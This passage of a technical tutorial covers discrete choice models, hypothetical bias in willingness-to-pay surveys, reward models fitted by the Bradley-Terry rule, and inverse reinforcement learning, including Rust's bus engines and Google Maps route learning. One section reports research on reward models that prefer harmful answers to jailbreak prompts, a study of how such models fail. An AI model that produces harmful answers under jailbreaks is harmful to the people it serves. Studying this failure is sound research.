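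A more serious problem is an attribute the model leaves out. Suppose every fast train guarantees a seat, no slow train does, and a seat is worth 0.5 in utility. A model with only time and fare would attribute the seat's utility to the 20 minutes saved. It would estimate the time coefficient as (1.0 + 0.5) / 20 = 0.075, and the value of an hour as 18 euros instead of 12. The fit would be perfect, so the output wouldn't reveal the error. Adding seats to the model wouldn't help, because the seat and the time saving always occur together. When two attributes occur together often but not always, the model can estimate their effects separately, but with wide margins of error.

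### The margin of error of a ratio

A ratio of two estimates has its own uncertainty. The usual approximation, the delta method, treats the ratio r as if it changed in a straight line when the coefficients change slightly:

$$\text{Var}(r) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(b_t) + r^2\, \text{Var}(b_c) - 2r\, \text{Cov}(b_t, b_c)}{b_c^2}$$

For the record of 2,000 trips, this gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.90 to 13.10 euros an hour. The covariance matters a lot here because the errors in the two coefficients largely move together, which makes the ratio much more precise than either coefficient.

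The approximation breaks down when the cost coefficient is close to zero relative to its standard error, because small errors in a divisor near zero can change the ratio enormously. Suppose the observer has only 100 trips at each fare, and the traveller took the fast train on 56 trips at one fare and 44 at the other. The estimated ratio is again 12 euros, and the delta method gives an interval of only 8.50 to 15.50. But someone who chose by tossing a coin could easily have produced the same record, and the ratio would be undefined for that person because both coefficients would be zero.

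Fieller's method reflects the uncertainty in the ratio more accurately than the delta method. It tests each possible ratio against the data and keeps those that aren't rejected. With 2,000 trips, the endpoints of its interval are within 10 cents of the delta method's. With 200 trips, it can't rule out any ratio. Readers should check that the cost coefficient is several standard errors from zero before trusting an interval for willingness to pay.

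### Surveys that pull attributes apart

In real timetables, faster trains tend to cost more and be more comfortable. Stated choice experiments, which marketing researchers call choice-based conjoint analysis, avoid this correlation by asking people to choose between invented options. According to Bliemer and Rose (2021), researchers first used them to test economic theory, for example whether indifference curves exist, and later used them in transport, health and marketing.

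To study how people trade off travel time, fare and having a seat, a researcher could combine two travel times, two fares and a seat or no seat into eight imaginary trips, and ask each person to choose between several pairs. Each combination appears once among the eight trips, so the three attributes are uncorrelated. If one trip in a pair is faster, cheaper and has a seat, nearly everyone will pick it, and researchers learn nothing about trade-offs from the answer. Newer designs leave out such pairs and are meant to give more precise estimates from the same number of people.

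Many surveys also let people choose none of the products. Researchers can then estimate total willingness to pay, the price at which buying a product has the same utility as not buying it. To estimate a trade-off ratio, they only need to know how people choose between products. This difference affects how far we can trust the answers.

### What people say they would pay

Méango and colleagues note that economists long regarded hypothetical bias as a reason to reject stated choices, except when valuing things like natural and cultural resources. Reviews differ widely on the size of the bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both stated and actual willingness to pay for the same product, and found that stated amounts were 21% higher on average. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*,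 a review of 159 comparisons from 50 papers, found that stated amounts were on average about 3.2 times the actual ones.

Part of the gap may come from the goods studied, since Schmidt and Bijmolt considered only private goods and services. Extreme cases can also raise an average, and they excluded two such cases, including one in which people said they would pay $109 but paid $12.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that conjoint-type methods, in which people choose between products, overstate actual willingness to pay more than asking people directly what they would pay. For everyday goods, their model predicts that direct questions overstate it by 9% and conjoint-type methods by 19%. For speciality goods, which people search for more carefully, the figures are 28% and 40%. One explanation they suggest is that people who compare many products focus on which is cheaper and lose sight of the actual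 prices. Marketing textbooks often recommend conjoint analysis over direct questions because choosing between products feels more like shopping.

In *Effects of payment vehicle non-attendance in choice experiments on value estimates*, Koetse points to people who ignore the price entirely. Their answers push the estimated cost coefficient towards zero, which raises every willingness-to-pay estimate because this coefficient is the denominator.

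Hypothetical choices often bias trade-off ratios less than total willingness to pay. Haghani and colleagues found many studies with bias in the totals but none in the ratios, once the researchers had corrected for scale. For example, people in a hypothetical experiment said they would buy a beef steak much more often than people who had to pay, but both groups valued the differences between steaks similarly. In *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, Aoki and Akai (2022) likewise found that participants in Japan valued a gram of avoided carbon emissions at 0.53 yen when they really bought mandarin oranges, and at 0.52 yen in a hypothetical laboratory survey.

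Hypothetical choices seem to be more biased when they involve moral goods. One experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe found a clear bias when people chose how much to give to a wildlife campaign, but none when they chose a voucher for themselves. The experimenters' explanation was that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and in a survey they can do so without giving any money.

Travel time is an exception to the tendency of surveys to overstate what people would pay. In several studies, drivers' actual choices implied that they would pay more to save time than their survey answers implied. In one laboratory experiment, the hypothetical and real choices offered the same options, but the real ones led to actual waiting and payments. The value of time implied by the hypothetical choices was 70% of the value implied by the real ones. This would make sense if people find an imaginary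 delay even easier to ignore than an imaginary payment. Another study found the reverse for public transport in Australia, so it is unclear whether to adjust a survey figure for train passengers up or down.

Researchers have tried to reduce the bias at the source. One method is to make one of the choices real, so that participants might have to buy what they picked, but this requires a product that already exists. A less expensive method is "cheap talk", a short text that warns people about the bias before they answer. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve studies that tested such texts and published their wording. Three found that the warning reduced the bias, and four had mixed results.

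### When the average describes nobody

The model so far uses the same pair of coefficients for everyone in the data. Greene, in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, calls the plain logit model "insufficiently heterogeneous". A small example shows what can go wrong.

Suppose half of the passengers value an hour at 6 euros and the other half at 30. They all have a cost coefficient of −0.25 per euro, and their time coefficients are −0.025 and −0.125 per minute. We offer everyone a train that saves 20 minutes, first for 3 euros extra and then for 5. In the first group, 44% take it at the lower price and 32% at the higher one. In the second group, 85% take it at the lower price and 78% at the higher one. An analyst who sees only the combined shares, 64% and 55%, and fits one logit model will find that an hour is worth about 18 euros.

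Nobody in the data has this value, yet the pooled model forecasts well. It correctly predicts that 31% will take the fast train if the extra fare rises to 10 euros. The model is good enough for estimating ticket sales, but it would be wrong about everyone if it were used to decide which train to recommend to a given passenger. Its cost coefficient is also closer to zero, at −0.20, because it treats differences between people as noise.

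To find the two groups, the analyst needs several choices from each person. A latent class model assumes a fixed number of groups, each with its own coefficients, and jointly estimates the coefficients and the share of people in each group. The analyst can then calculate the probability that a person belongs to each group. Someone who turns down the fast train once at 3 euros extra belongs to the first group with probability 0.79. After three refusals in a row, the probability is 0.98.

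Mixed logit replaces the types with a continuous distribution of coefficients, such as a bell curve whose mean and spread the analyst estimates. The probability of a choice is the average of the logit probabilities over that distribution f:

$$P(\text{fast}) = \int \frac{e^{V_F(b)}}{e^{V_F(b)} + e^{V_S(b)}}\, f(b)\, db$$

This integral generally has no formula, so a computer approximates it by drawing many sets of coefficients and averaging the results. The analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution, and a poor choice can distort the results. A bell curve for the cost coefficient always includes some people whose coefficient is almost zero, which makes their willingness to pay enormous, and some whose coefficient is positive, which implies that they prefer to pay more. Many analysts therefore use a distribution that keeps the coefficient negative. A bell curve would also fit our two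 groups badly, since it would put most people in the empty middle between them.

Hierarchical Bayes methods can use the same model to estimate coefficients for each person. They use the population's distribution as a starting guess about each person's coefficients and update it with that person's choices. A person's estimates are close to the population average after two questions but mostly reflect her own answers after fifty. Individual trade-offs estimated from a short survey may therefore make people look more alike than they are.

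Mixed logit keeps some of the restrictions of the logit rule. Suppose the railway adds a second slow train with the same fare, travel time and departure time as the first. Our traveller gains nothing new, so the probability that she takes the fast train should stay at about 0.56. The logit rule predicts 0.39, because it keeps the odds between the fast train and the original slow one fixed. It also gives the new train its own independent noise, although factors such as luggage or a friend on the platform would affect both slow trains in the same way.

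This property is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". In a mixed logit model, it no longer holds for the population as a whole, but it still holds for each person. Huch and Keane tested it on households' purchases of laundry detergent and strongly rejected independent noise, even after allowing for many differences between households. Allowing correlated noise changed the predictions of what people would buy instead of their usual product. They also trained a neural network to approximate the choice probabilities in models with correlated noise, which makes these models much faster to fit. Other researchers use neural networks for the systematic utility itself.

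### What a pooled utility function ranks

Pooling different people's choices also affects chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a utility function, called a reward model, to these comparisons, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The standard fitting method is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit rule for pairs. It gives each answer one utility, although raters may want different things.

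*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a model trained on raters' comparisons of answers learns when those comparisons depend on "hidden context". This is anything that affects the raters' judgements but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they had. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

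This follows from the matching condition in the train example. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must match its observed one, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the utilities finite. An answer with a higher fitted utility has a higher predicted win rate against the same rivals, so ranking the answers by utility must give the same order as ranking them by win rate.

Suppose there are three answers and two kinds of raters, who always pick the answer they like better:

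| Answer | Utility for 60% of raters | Utility for 40% of raters | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Answer A has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to B. But the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, because every rater prefers B to C. If the developers had left out C, the model would have ranked A first. The ranking therefore depends on which other answers are in the data. The raters who prefer A to B could also make the model rank A first if they all falsely claimed to prefer C to B, because B would then win only 40% of its comparisons.

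In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from this advice and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 units. But users prefer the response without the advice in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

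A better way to fit the model wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone when there is hidden context. A rater who badly needs the grant information and one who slightly prefers it give the same answer. If the 20% gained only 1 unit, the data would look identical, but the average utility would be negative and leaving out the advice would be right.

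When hidden context acts like ordinary noise, affecting each answer independently and with the same distribution, the Bradley-Terry ranking does match the ranking by average utility under mild conditions. Borda count can also be an advantage, because it gives less weight to extreme utilities and limits the influence of a small group with very strong preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on this data and checked how they scored answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks. One trained only on the harmlessness data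 did so for 3.7%, but was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to harmless questions. A model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of utilities instead of one. In the simpler version, the range for answer a is a bell curve with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

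$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide curve suggests that raters disagree about the answer for reasons the model can't see, and it stays wide however much data there is. The method can therefore reveal hidden context that nobody recorded. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two.

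The reward models with the wider output were safer than the standard model only when they ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their range, which penalises an answer that some raters would strongly dislike. Ranked this way, they preferred the harmful answer for 20.3% and 13.4% of jailbreaks. Ranked by average score, they preferred it for 30.5% and 32.1%, slightly more often than the standard model. With the bottom 1% ranking, accuracy on helpfulness was about 66%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The researchers measured only which answers the reward models preferred, and did not train a chatbot with them.

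This caution suits jailbreaks, where a harmful answer is much worse than an unhelpful one, but it wouldn't necessarily help the students who need a grant. The method penalises answers that divide raters, but the comparisons still don't show which side has more to lose.

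## Inferring rewards from sequences of decisions

For the car owner in the first section, keeping her car was worth only 4.6 because it might break down next year, while replacing it was worth 6. If her choices follow the logit rule, this gap of 1.4 leads her to replace the car 80% of the time. An analyst who fitted an ordinary logit model would conclude that replacing the car gives her 1.4 more this year than keeping it, when it actually gives her 4 less (6 instead of 10). The estimate combines what she gets from a new car now with the benefit of avoiding a breakdown later.

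To separate the two, the analyst needs to know how much she values each state the car could be in next year. That depends on what she would do next year, which depends on what she expects for the year after, and so on.

### The soft Bellman equation

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman dealt with this regress by defining the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that could follow it. The version for people whose choices look random is the soft Bellman equation. Let r(s,a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) the probability that state s′ comes next. V(s) now stands for the value of being in state s before choosing. Then

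$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s') \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Q(s,a) is the total utility of an action, which is its reward now plus the discounted value of what it leads to. The choice rule is the logit rule with Q as the utility:

$$P(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

Bellman's original equation sets V(s) to the highest Q, and the logarithm in the soft version gives a slightly higher value. With two actions that both have a Q of 0, V is ln 2, or about 0.69. The person expects to do better than 0 because she can take whichever action has the higher random term. Kang shows that this advantage is never more than the logarithm of the number of actions.

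A small example is a bus whose engine is either fresh or worn. Each year the garage manager keeps the engine or replaces it. Keeping it costs nothing if it is fresh and 1 if it is worn, and the bus starts the next year with a worn engine. Replacing it costs 3 in either condition, and the bus starts the next year with a fresh engine. The discount factor is 0.9.

A computer can solve the equations by starting with any guess for V, calculating Q, using Q to calculate a new V, and repeating. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least 10%, because the discount factor is 0.9. The solution is V = −6.61 for a fresh engine and V = −7.45 for a worn one. Keeping a worn engine has a Q of −1 + 0.9 × (−7.45) = −7.71, and replacing it has a Q of −3 + 0.9 × (−6.61) = −8.95. The manager therefore replaces 22% of worn engines. The same calculation gives 10% for fresh ones.

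An analyst who ignored the future would conclude from the fresh engines that a replacement costs 2.24. The missing 0.76 is what the manager would pay to start next year with a fresh engine.

### Two explanations of the same probabilities

Economists and machine-learning researchers use these equations but explain the randomness differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the manager always takes the best action given everything he knows, including things the analyst can't see, such as a rattle in the engine or a mechanic's holiday. The model represents these hidden factors with a random term for each action, drawn from a Gumbel distribution as in the models for single choices, here with an average of zero.

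Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has no hidden influences. The person chooses probabilities instead of actions, and gets a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is the entropy of the probabilities, so in each state the person maximises

$$\sum_a P(a)\, Q(s,a) - \sum_a P(a) \ln P(a)$$

The solution is the logit rule, and the maximum is the same logarithm as in the soft Bellman equation. With two equally good actions, the best plan is to toss a coin, which has an entropy of 0.69. The economists' decision-maker expects to gain the same amount by following the random terms. Kang proves that the two models give the same probabilities whenever the noise and the bonus are on the same scale, so no one can tell them apart from a record of states and actions.

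Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake. They point to one possible justification, a model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which entropy measures how hard it is to find out about the options. But that model covers a single choice, and extending it to a sequence would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

The explanation matters when someone acts on the results. Suppose the bus company replaces the manager with a rule that always takes the action with the higher Q. In the example, this rule never replaces an engine, and its total discounted cost for a worn engine is 10. The manager's own decisions lead to running and replacement costs of 12.39. If he was responding to rattles and holidays, his decisions also saved the company 4.94 in ways the analyst didn't see. His net cost was then 7.45, so switching to the rule is a mistake. If he just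 liked variety, the rule saves the company 2.39.

### From winning margins to matching totals

The methods for finding the reward function all start from a record of states and actions, and they usually take the discount factor as given. They differ in what else they need and in what they return:

| Method | What else goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | Features of each action, transition probabilities | One reward function |
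| Feature matching | Features, transition probabilities or a simulator | A way of behaving |
| Bayesian inference | Prior beliefs about rewards, transition probabilities | A probability distribution over reward functions |
| Maximum causal entropy | Features, transition probabilities | A weight for each feature |
| Nested fixed point | A formula for the reward, transition probabilities | Coefficients with standard errors |
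| Two-step method | A formula for the reward, transition probabilities | Similar coefficients, usually less precise |
| Adversarial methods | Usually a simulator | A way of behaving, sometimes also a reward function |
| GLADIUS | The reward of one action in each state | A reward for every action in the states on record |

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so they looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. Later researchers required a larger margin for alternatives that differ more from what the person did.

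Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that this treats the person's behaviour as clearly better than the alternatives. People make mistakes, and they care about things the features leave out. If the bus manager replaces one of two identical engines and keeps the other, neither action can be clearly better.

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed that you can do as well as a person without finding their reward function. In the long run, the bus manager replaces 20 engines and runs a worn engine for 62 years in every 100 bus-years. Ignoring discounting, any policy with the same two totals costs the same as his, whatever the cost of a replacement or a year with a worn engine. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm therefore searches for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals match the person's. A match guarantees equal performance if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, but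 it doesn't reveal the weights.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, assigns a prior probability to every reward function, then raises the probability of those that make the observed actions likely. It outputs a sample of plausible reward functions, which shows how uncertain the answer is. The model uses the logit rule with Bellman's original equation, so it assumes the person sometimes makes mistakes but plans as if she never will again. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's method picks the most probable reward function under a prior that expects most rewards to be zero.

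### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies can match a person's feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond what the record shows. The solution again follows the logit rule and the soft Bellman equation, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

The word "causal" means that the entropy includes only the randomness in the person's own choices. Ziebart's first version, from 2008, measured the entropy of whole sequences, including randomness from chance events. In an uncertain environment, it makes risky actions look attractive just because their outcomes vary.

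The algorithm finds the weights θ that make the observed actions most probable. Rawat and Rust give the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln L = \underbrace{\mu_{\text{observed}}}_{\text{totals in the record}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t \beta^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{totals the model predicts}}$$

Here f(s,a) is the list of features, and the observed totals use the same discounting as the predicted ones. In each round, the computer solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, follows the resulting choices forward to predict the feature totals, and moves the weights in the direction of the gradient.

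Suppose the current guess is that an engine replacement costs 2 instead of 3. The model then predicts 34 replacements in 100 bus-years, but the record contains 20. The observed count minus the predicted count is negative, so the algorithm lowers the weight on replacements, which makes them more costly. It stops when the predicted totals match the observed ones. The best-fitting logit model for single choices also matches these totals, but its predicted totals don't depend on where each choice leads.

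### Rust's bus engines

Economists had solved much the same problem more than a decade before Ng and Russell's paper. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), John Rust studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust had ten years of monthly odometer readings and engine replacement records for 104 buses.

In the model, Zurcher decides every month whether to replace each bus's engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. If he keeps the engine, he pays an operating cost that rises linearly with mileage. If he replaces it, he pays a fixed cost and the mileage resets to zero. Rust estimated the transition probabilities from the odometer readings, in which a bus moved up one step in about 64% of months.

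Rust estimated the two costs with the nested fixed point algorithm. An outer loop tries different values for the costs. For each pair of values, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation, and the logit rule then gives the probability of every decision in the record. The outer loop adjusts the costs until the record is as probable as possible. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, so the estimates come with standard errors.

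Rust fixed the monthly discount factor at 0.9999 in advance. The fitted replacement cost was then 9.76, and the fitted monthly operating cost rose by 0.0026 for every 5,000 miles. Both numbers are in units set by the size of the noise, so neither means much alone. Their ratio is about 3,700, so Zurcher acted as if one replacement cost as much as 3,700 months of the extra operating cost from 5,000 more miles.

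We can convert this ratio into dollars if we know the price of a replacement from another source. If a replacement cost 8,000 dollars, the monthly operating cost would rise by about 2.15 dollars for every 5,000 miles on the engine. An engine with 200,000 miles would then cost 86 dollars a month more to run than a new one. The ratio is fairly trustworthy, because the operating-cost coefficient in its denominator is about four standard errors from zero. But the costs are inferred from Zurcher's decisions, so they may include things that were never billed, such as the trouble caused by a breakdown on the road.

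Rust also fitted a version in which Zurcher ignores the future. In that version, the replacement cost was 7.31 and the operating cost rose by 0.070 a month per step, a ratio of only 104. If a replacement again costs 8,000 dollars, an engine with 200,000 miles would cost about 3,100 dollars a month more to run than a new one. A manager who looked only at the current month would need a monthly saving of that size to buy an engine that will last for years. This version also fitted the record less well.

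Rust's model had only 90 states, so a computer could solve the inner loop quickly, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Ten variables with 20 values each give about 10 trillion states, and the inner loop has to cover all of them for every proposal.

### Working backwards from how often people choose

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop in 1993. Their two-step method first estimates how often the person takes each action in each state, then works back from these frequencies to the rewards. It relies on a rearrangement of the choice rule:

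$$V(s) = Q(s,a) - \ln P(a|s)$$

An analyst can do the calculation by hand in the small bus example. Suppose the manager replaced 22.5% of worn engines and 9.6% of fresh ones. The log odds of replacing are −1.24 and −2.24. An engine's state next year depends only on whether the manager keeps or replaces it now, so the difference of 1.00 must be the extra cost of running a worn engine this year.

Applying the rearranged rule to the decision to keep the engine gives the difference in value between a fresh engine and a worn one:

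$$V_{\text{fresh}} - V_{\text{worn}} = 1.00 - \ln 0.904 + \ln 0.775 = 0.85$$

After discounting, a fresh engine next year is worth 0.76, so a replacement costs 2.24 + 0.76 = 3.00. The analyst got both answers right without solving the soft Bellman equation. The calculation assumes that keeping a fresh engine has a reward of zero and that a replacement costs the same in both states, and the record can't confirm either assumption. Without assumptions like these, many reward functions produce identical choices.

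The method's weakness is its first step, estimating the frequency of each choice. If the record contains only ten years with fresh engines and the manager replaced none of them, the estimated replacement frequency is zero, which has no logarithm. Smoothing the frequencies avoids this, but errors in them still carry over into the rewards. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed using the estimated rewards to calculate better frequencies, then repeating both steps. If the estimates stop changing, they match those Rust's algorithm would produce from the same choices.

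Both methods also need the transition probabilities. These are easy to estimate for mileage, but Kang points out that the data required grows very quickly with the number of variables.

### Training against a classifier

Someone who only wants to copy a person's behaviour can skip the reward function and train a model to predict the next action from the state. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) shows that this is strictly easier than inferring rewards. Any correct solution to the inverse problem also copies the behaviour, but a perfect copy may give no information about the rewards. A copy is enough if circumstances stay the same, but it gives no principled way to predict what the bus manager would do if engines became twice as expensive.

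Adversarial methods began as a more elaborate form of copying. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains one neural network to produce behaviour and another to distinguish it from the person's. The first network is rewarded when the second misclassifies its behaviour as the person's. Training is complete when the second network does no better than chance, because the two sets of behaviour then contain the same states and actions in the same proportions. But the second network then gives every action a 50% chance of being the person's, so it contains no information about which actions the person prefers.

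In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues split the second network's score into two parts, one meant to capture the reward and the other to absorb the value of where an action leads. They tested this on a simulated four-legged ant by disabling two of its legs after training. An ant trained by plain imitation failed completely, but a damaged ant trained on the recovered reward function learned a new way to crawl.

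Their proof that the method finds the true reward assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that rewards depend only on the state. Neither assumption holds for the bus manager, because his buses cover different distances each month and replacing an engine has its own cost.

Economists have adapted the method to cases where they know the reward of one action. In a 2026 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang examined readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to go on. The researchers set the reward for quitting at zero and included the text of the episodes in the state. Their simulations suggest that publishers would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and giving away the weaker ones, where readers might otherwise stop.

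### GLADIUS

Kang and colleagues designed their estimator, GLADIUS, to recover rewards from a fixed record, without a simulator or an estimate of the transition probabilities. It uses two neural networks. The first estimates Q(s,a). The second, ζ(s,a), estimates the average value of the next state. Once both are trained, the reward follows from the soft Bellman equation:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta\, \zeta(s,a)$$

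The first network is trained to make the observed actions probable, which determines the differences in Q between the actions in a state. In each state, the analyst already knows the reward of one action. The network is also trained to satisfy the soft Bellman equation for that action, which determines the overall level of Q.

The second goal is hard to meet because the record contains only one next state for each decision. Suppose the car has a 30% chance of breaking down, and the value of the owner's next state is −20 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average is −6, but every observation is either −20 or 0, so even a perfect Q would have an average squared error of 68. Training the network to reduce this error would favour functions that understate how bad breakdowns are, because outcomes with similar values produce smaller errors. GLADIUS uses the second network to estimate how much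 of the squared error comes from chance, and subtracts it.

Kang and colleagues prove that training converges to the true answer as the record and the training time grow, provided the networks can represent it and meet some technical conditions. They tested GLADIUS on simulated versions of Rust's bus problem, including one with very many states, and report that it matched or outperformed existing methods. The true rewards are known in a simulation, so these tests show that the method can find them when its assumptions hold, but not that the assumptions hold for people. Rawat and Rust note an easily overlooked assumption of methods that learn from observed transitions, which is that the person's expectations match what actually happens.

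Flexible methods also tend to lack the margins of error that Rust's estimates had. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) derive confidence intervals that remain valid when machine-learning models estimate the choice and transition probabilities. The intervals apply to quantities such as the total reward a different policy would bring, or what the person would gain or lose if some actions were no longer available.

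### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the approach to a network of 200 million road segments. Each segment is a state, each turn is an action, and the trip ends at the destination. Researchers at Google trained the model on 110 million trips taken over two weeks. The features of each segment included its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type.

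Learning rewards was more practical than copying drivers directly, because the best turn depends on the destination, and a copied policy would have to cover every combination of place and destination. The reward for each road segment is the same for all trips, so Google can calculate the rewards once, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route whenever someone asks for directions.

The reported gain of 16 to 24% is the relative increase in how often the model's best route exactly matched the one the traveller took, compared with a system that minimised travel time plus hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for car trips worldwide, and from about 45% to 56% for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the test cities.

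Exact match is a strict measure, since the average car trip had about 100 segments and one different turn counts as a failure. The overlap between the two routes, a more lenient measure, rose only from 69.1% to 72.1% for car trips worldwide. Neither measure shows whether travellers were happier with their routes. The travellers were also using Google's navigation at the time, so some of the routes presumably reflect the app's suggestions as well as the travellers' preferences.

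The researchers compared several kinds of reward function for car trips in nine test cities:

| Reward function | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches in test cities |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-set penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| Separate reward for every segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate rewards | 360 million | 50.3% |

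The linear version is the easiest to interpret. Dividing one of its coefficients by another would give a trade-off ratio, such as how many extra minutes drivers accept to avoid a kilometre of rough road. But the linear version achieved little more than a third of the total improvement. Most of the rest came from giving every segment its own reward, which applies only to that stretch of road.

Anyone can look up any of these 360 million numbers, but many don't describe preferences. One of the largest was on a road in Nottingham that Google's map wrongly marked as private because it has a gate. The gate is never closed and drivers use the road all the time, so the model learned a large bonus that cancelled the penalty for private roads. In Spokane, it learned a large penalty for a road segment that the map showed as open to cars, although posts blocked the way. These corrections improve the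 directions, but someone who read them as preferences would wrongly conclude that drivers especially like the Nottingham road and dislike the Spokane one.

The study's most accurate algorithm assumed that drivers weigh up all possible routes for the next ten segments and take the best route after that. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way, but the evidence is thin because the standard maximum-entropy method, which considers every route all the way to the destination, matched only 0.2 percentage points fewer trips. The stronger argument for the ten-segment version is that it trained 70% faster.

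## What choices cannot determine

In the small bus example, the analyst needed two assumptions to find the manager's costs, and a longer record could not have replaced them. The identification problem is whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine a utility function or only a set of candidates. Without further assumptions, one person's actions in one environment always leave several candidates, which can differ in what they imply the person likes.

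### A reward function that fits any behaviour

One member of the set is very easy to find. Give each action a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability:

$$r(s,a) = \ln P(a|s)$$

The exponentials of these rewards are the probabilities themselves, which add up to 1 in every state. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the soft Bellman equation holds with V(s) = 0 everywhere. Q(s,a) then equals the reward, and the logit rule returns the probabilities we started with. For the bus manager, this gives:

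| Action | True reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a fresh engine | 0 | −0.10 |
| Replace a fresh engine | −3 | −2.34 |
| Keep a worn engine | −1 | −0.25 |
| Replace a worn engine | −3 | −1.49 |

Both columns predict that he replaces 22% of worn engines and 10% of fresh ones, but the right-hand column explains nothing, because it only restates his behavior as a preference. In that column, he seldom replaces fresh engines because he dislikes doing so, and he doesn't care what condition the bus will be in next year.

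*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if every action has some chance of occurring, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour. This is true even of a manager who chooses by rolling dice, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a person is maximising anything. Afriat's test, by contrast, can show that a shopper isn't maximising a utility function.

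### Potential shaping

The other members of the set come from a change to the reward function called potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Pick any number h(s) for each state, and replace the reward r with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

Behaviour stays the same because the terms added to the total reward cancel along any path through the states. The first step adds $\beta h(s_1) - h(s_0)$. The second adds $\beta h(s_2) - h(s_1)$, which becomes $\beta^2 h(s_2) - \beta h(s_1)$ after discounting. The two terms with $h(s_1)$ cancel, and so do all the later ones, leaving only $-h(s_0)$. The person can't change the state she starts in, so every plan's total changes by the same amount. In the soft Bellman equation, every action's $Q$ falls by $h(s)$, and the logit rule depends only on the differences between actions'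 $Q$ values. The log-probability reward is the case where $h$ is the value function $V$.

Consider a man with a flat in the city (state A) and a cottage on the coast (state B). He gets a reward of 1 for each week at the cottage and 0 for each week in the city. At the end of the week he either stays where he is or drives to the other place, and he doesn't mind the drive. His discount factor is 0.9. Now shape his reward function with h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10:

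| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the city | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Drive to the cottage | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
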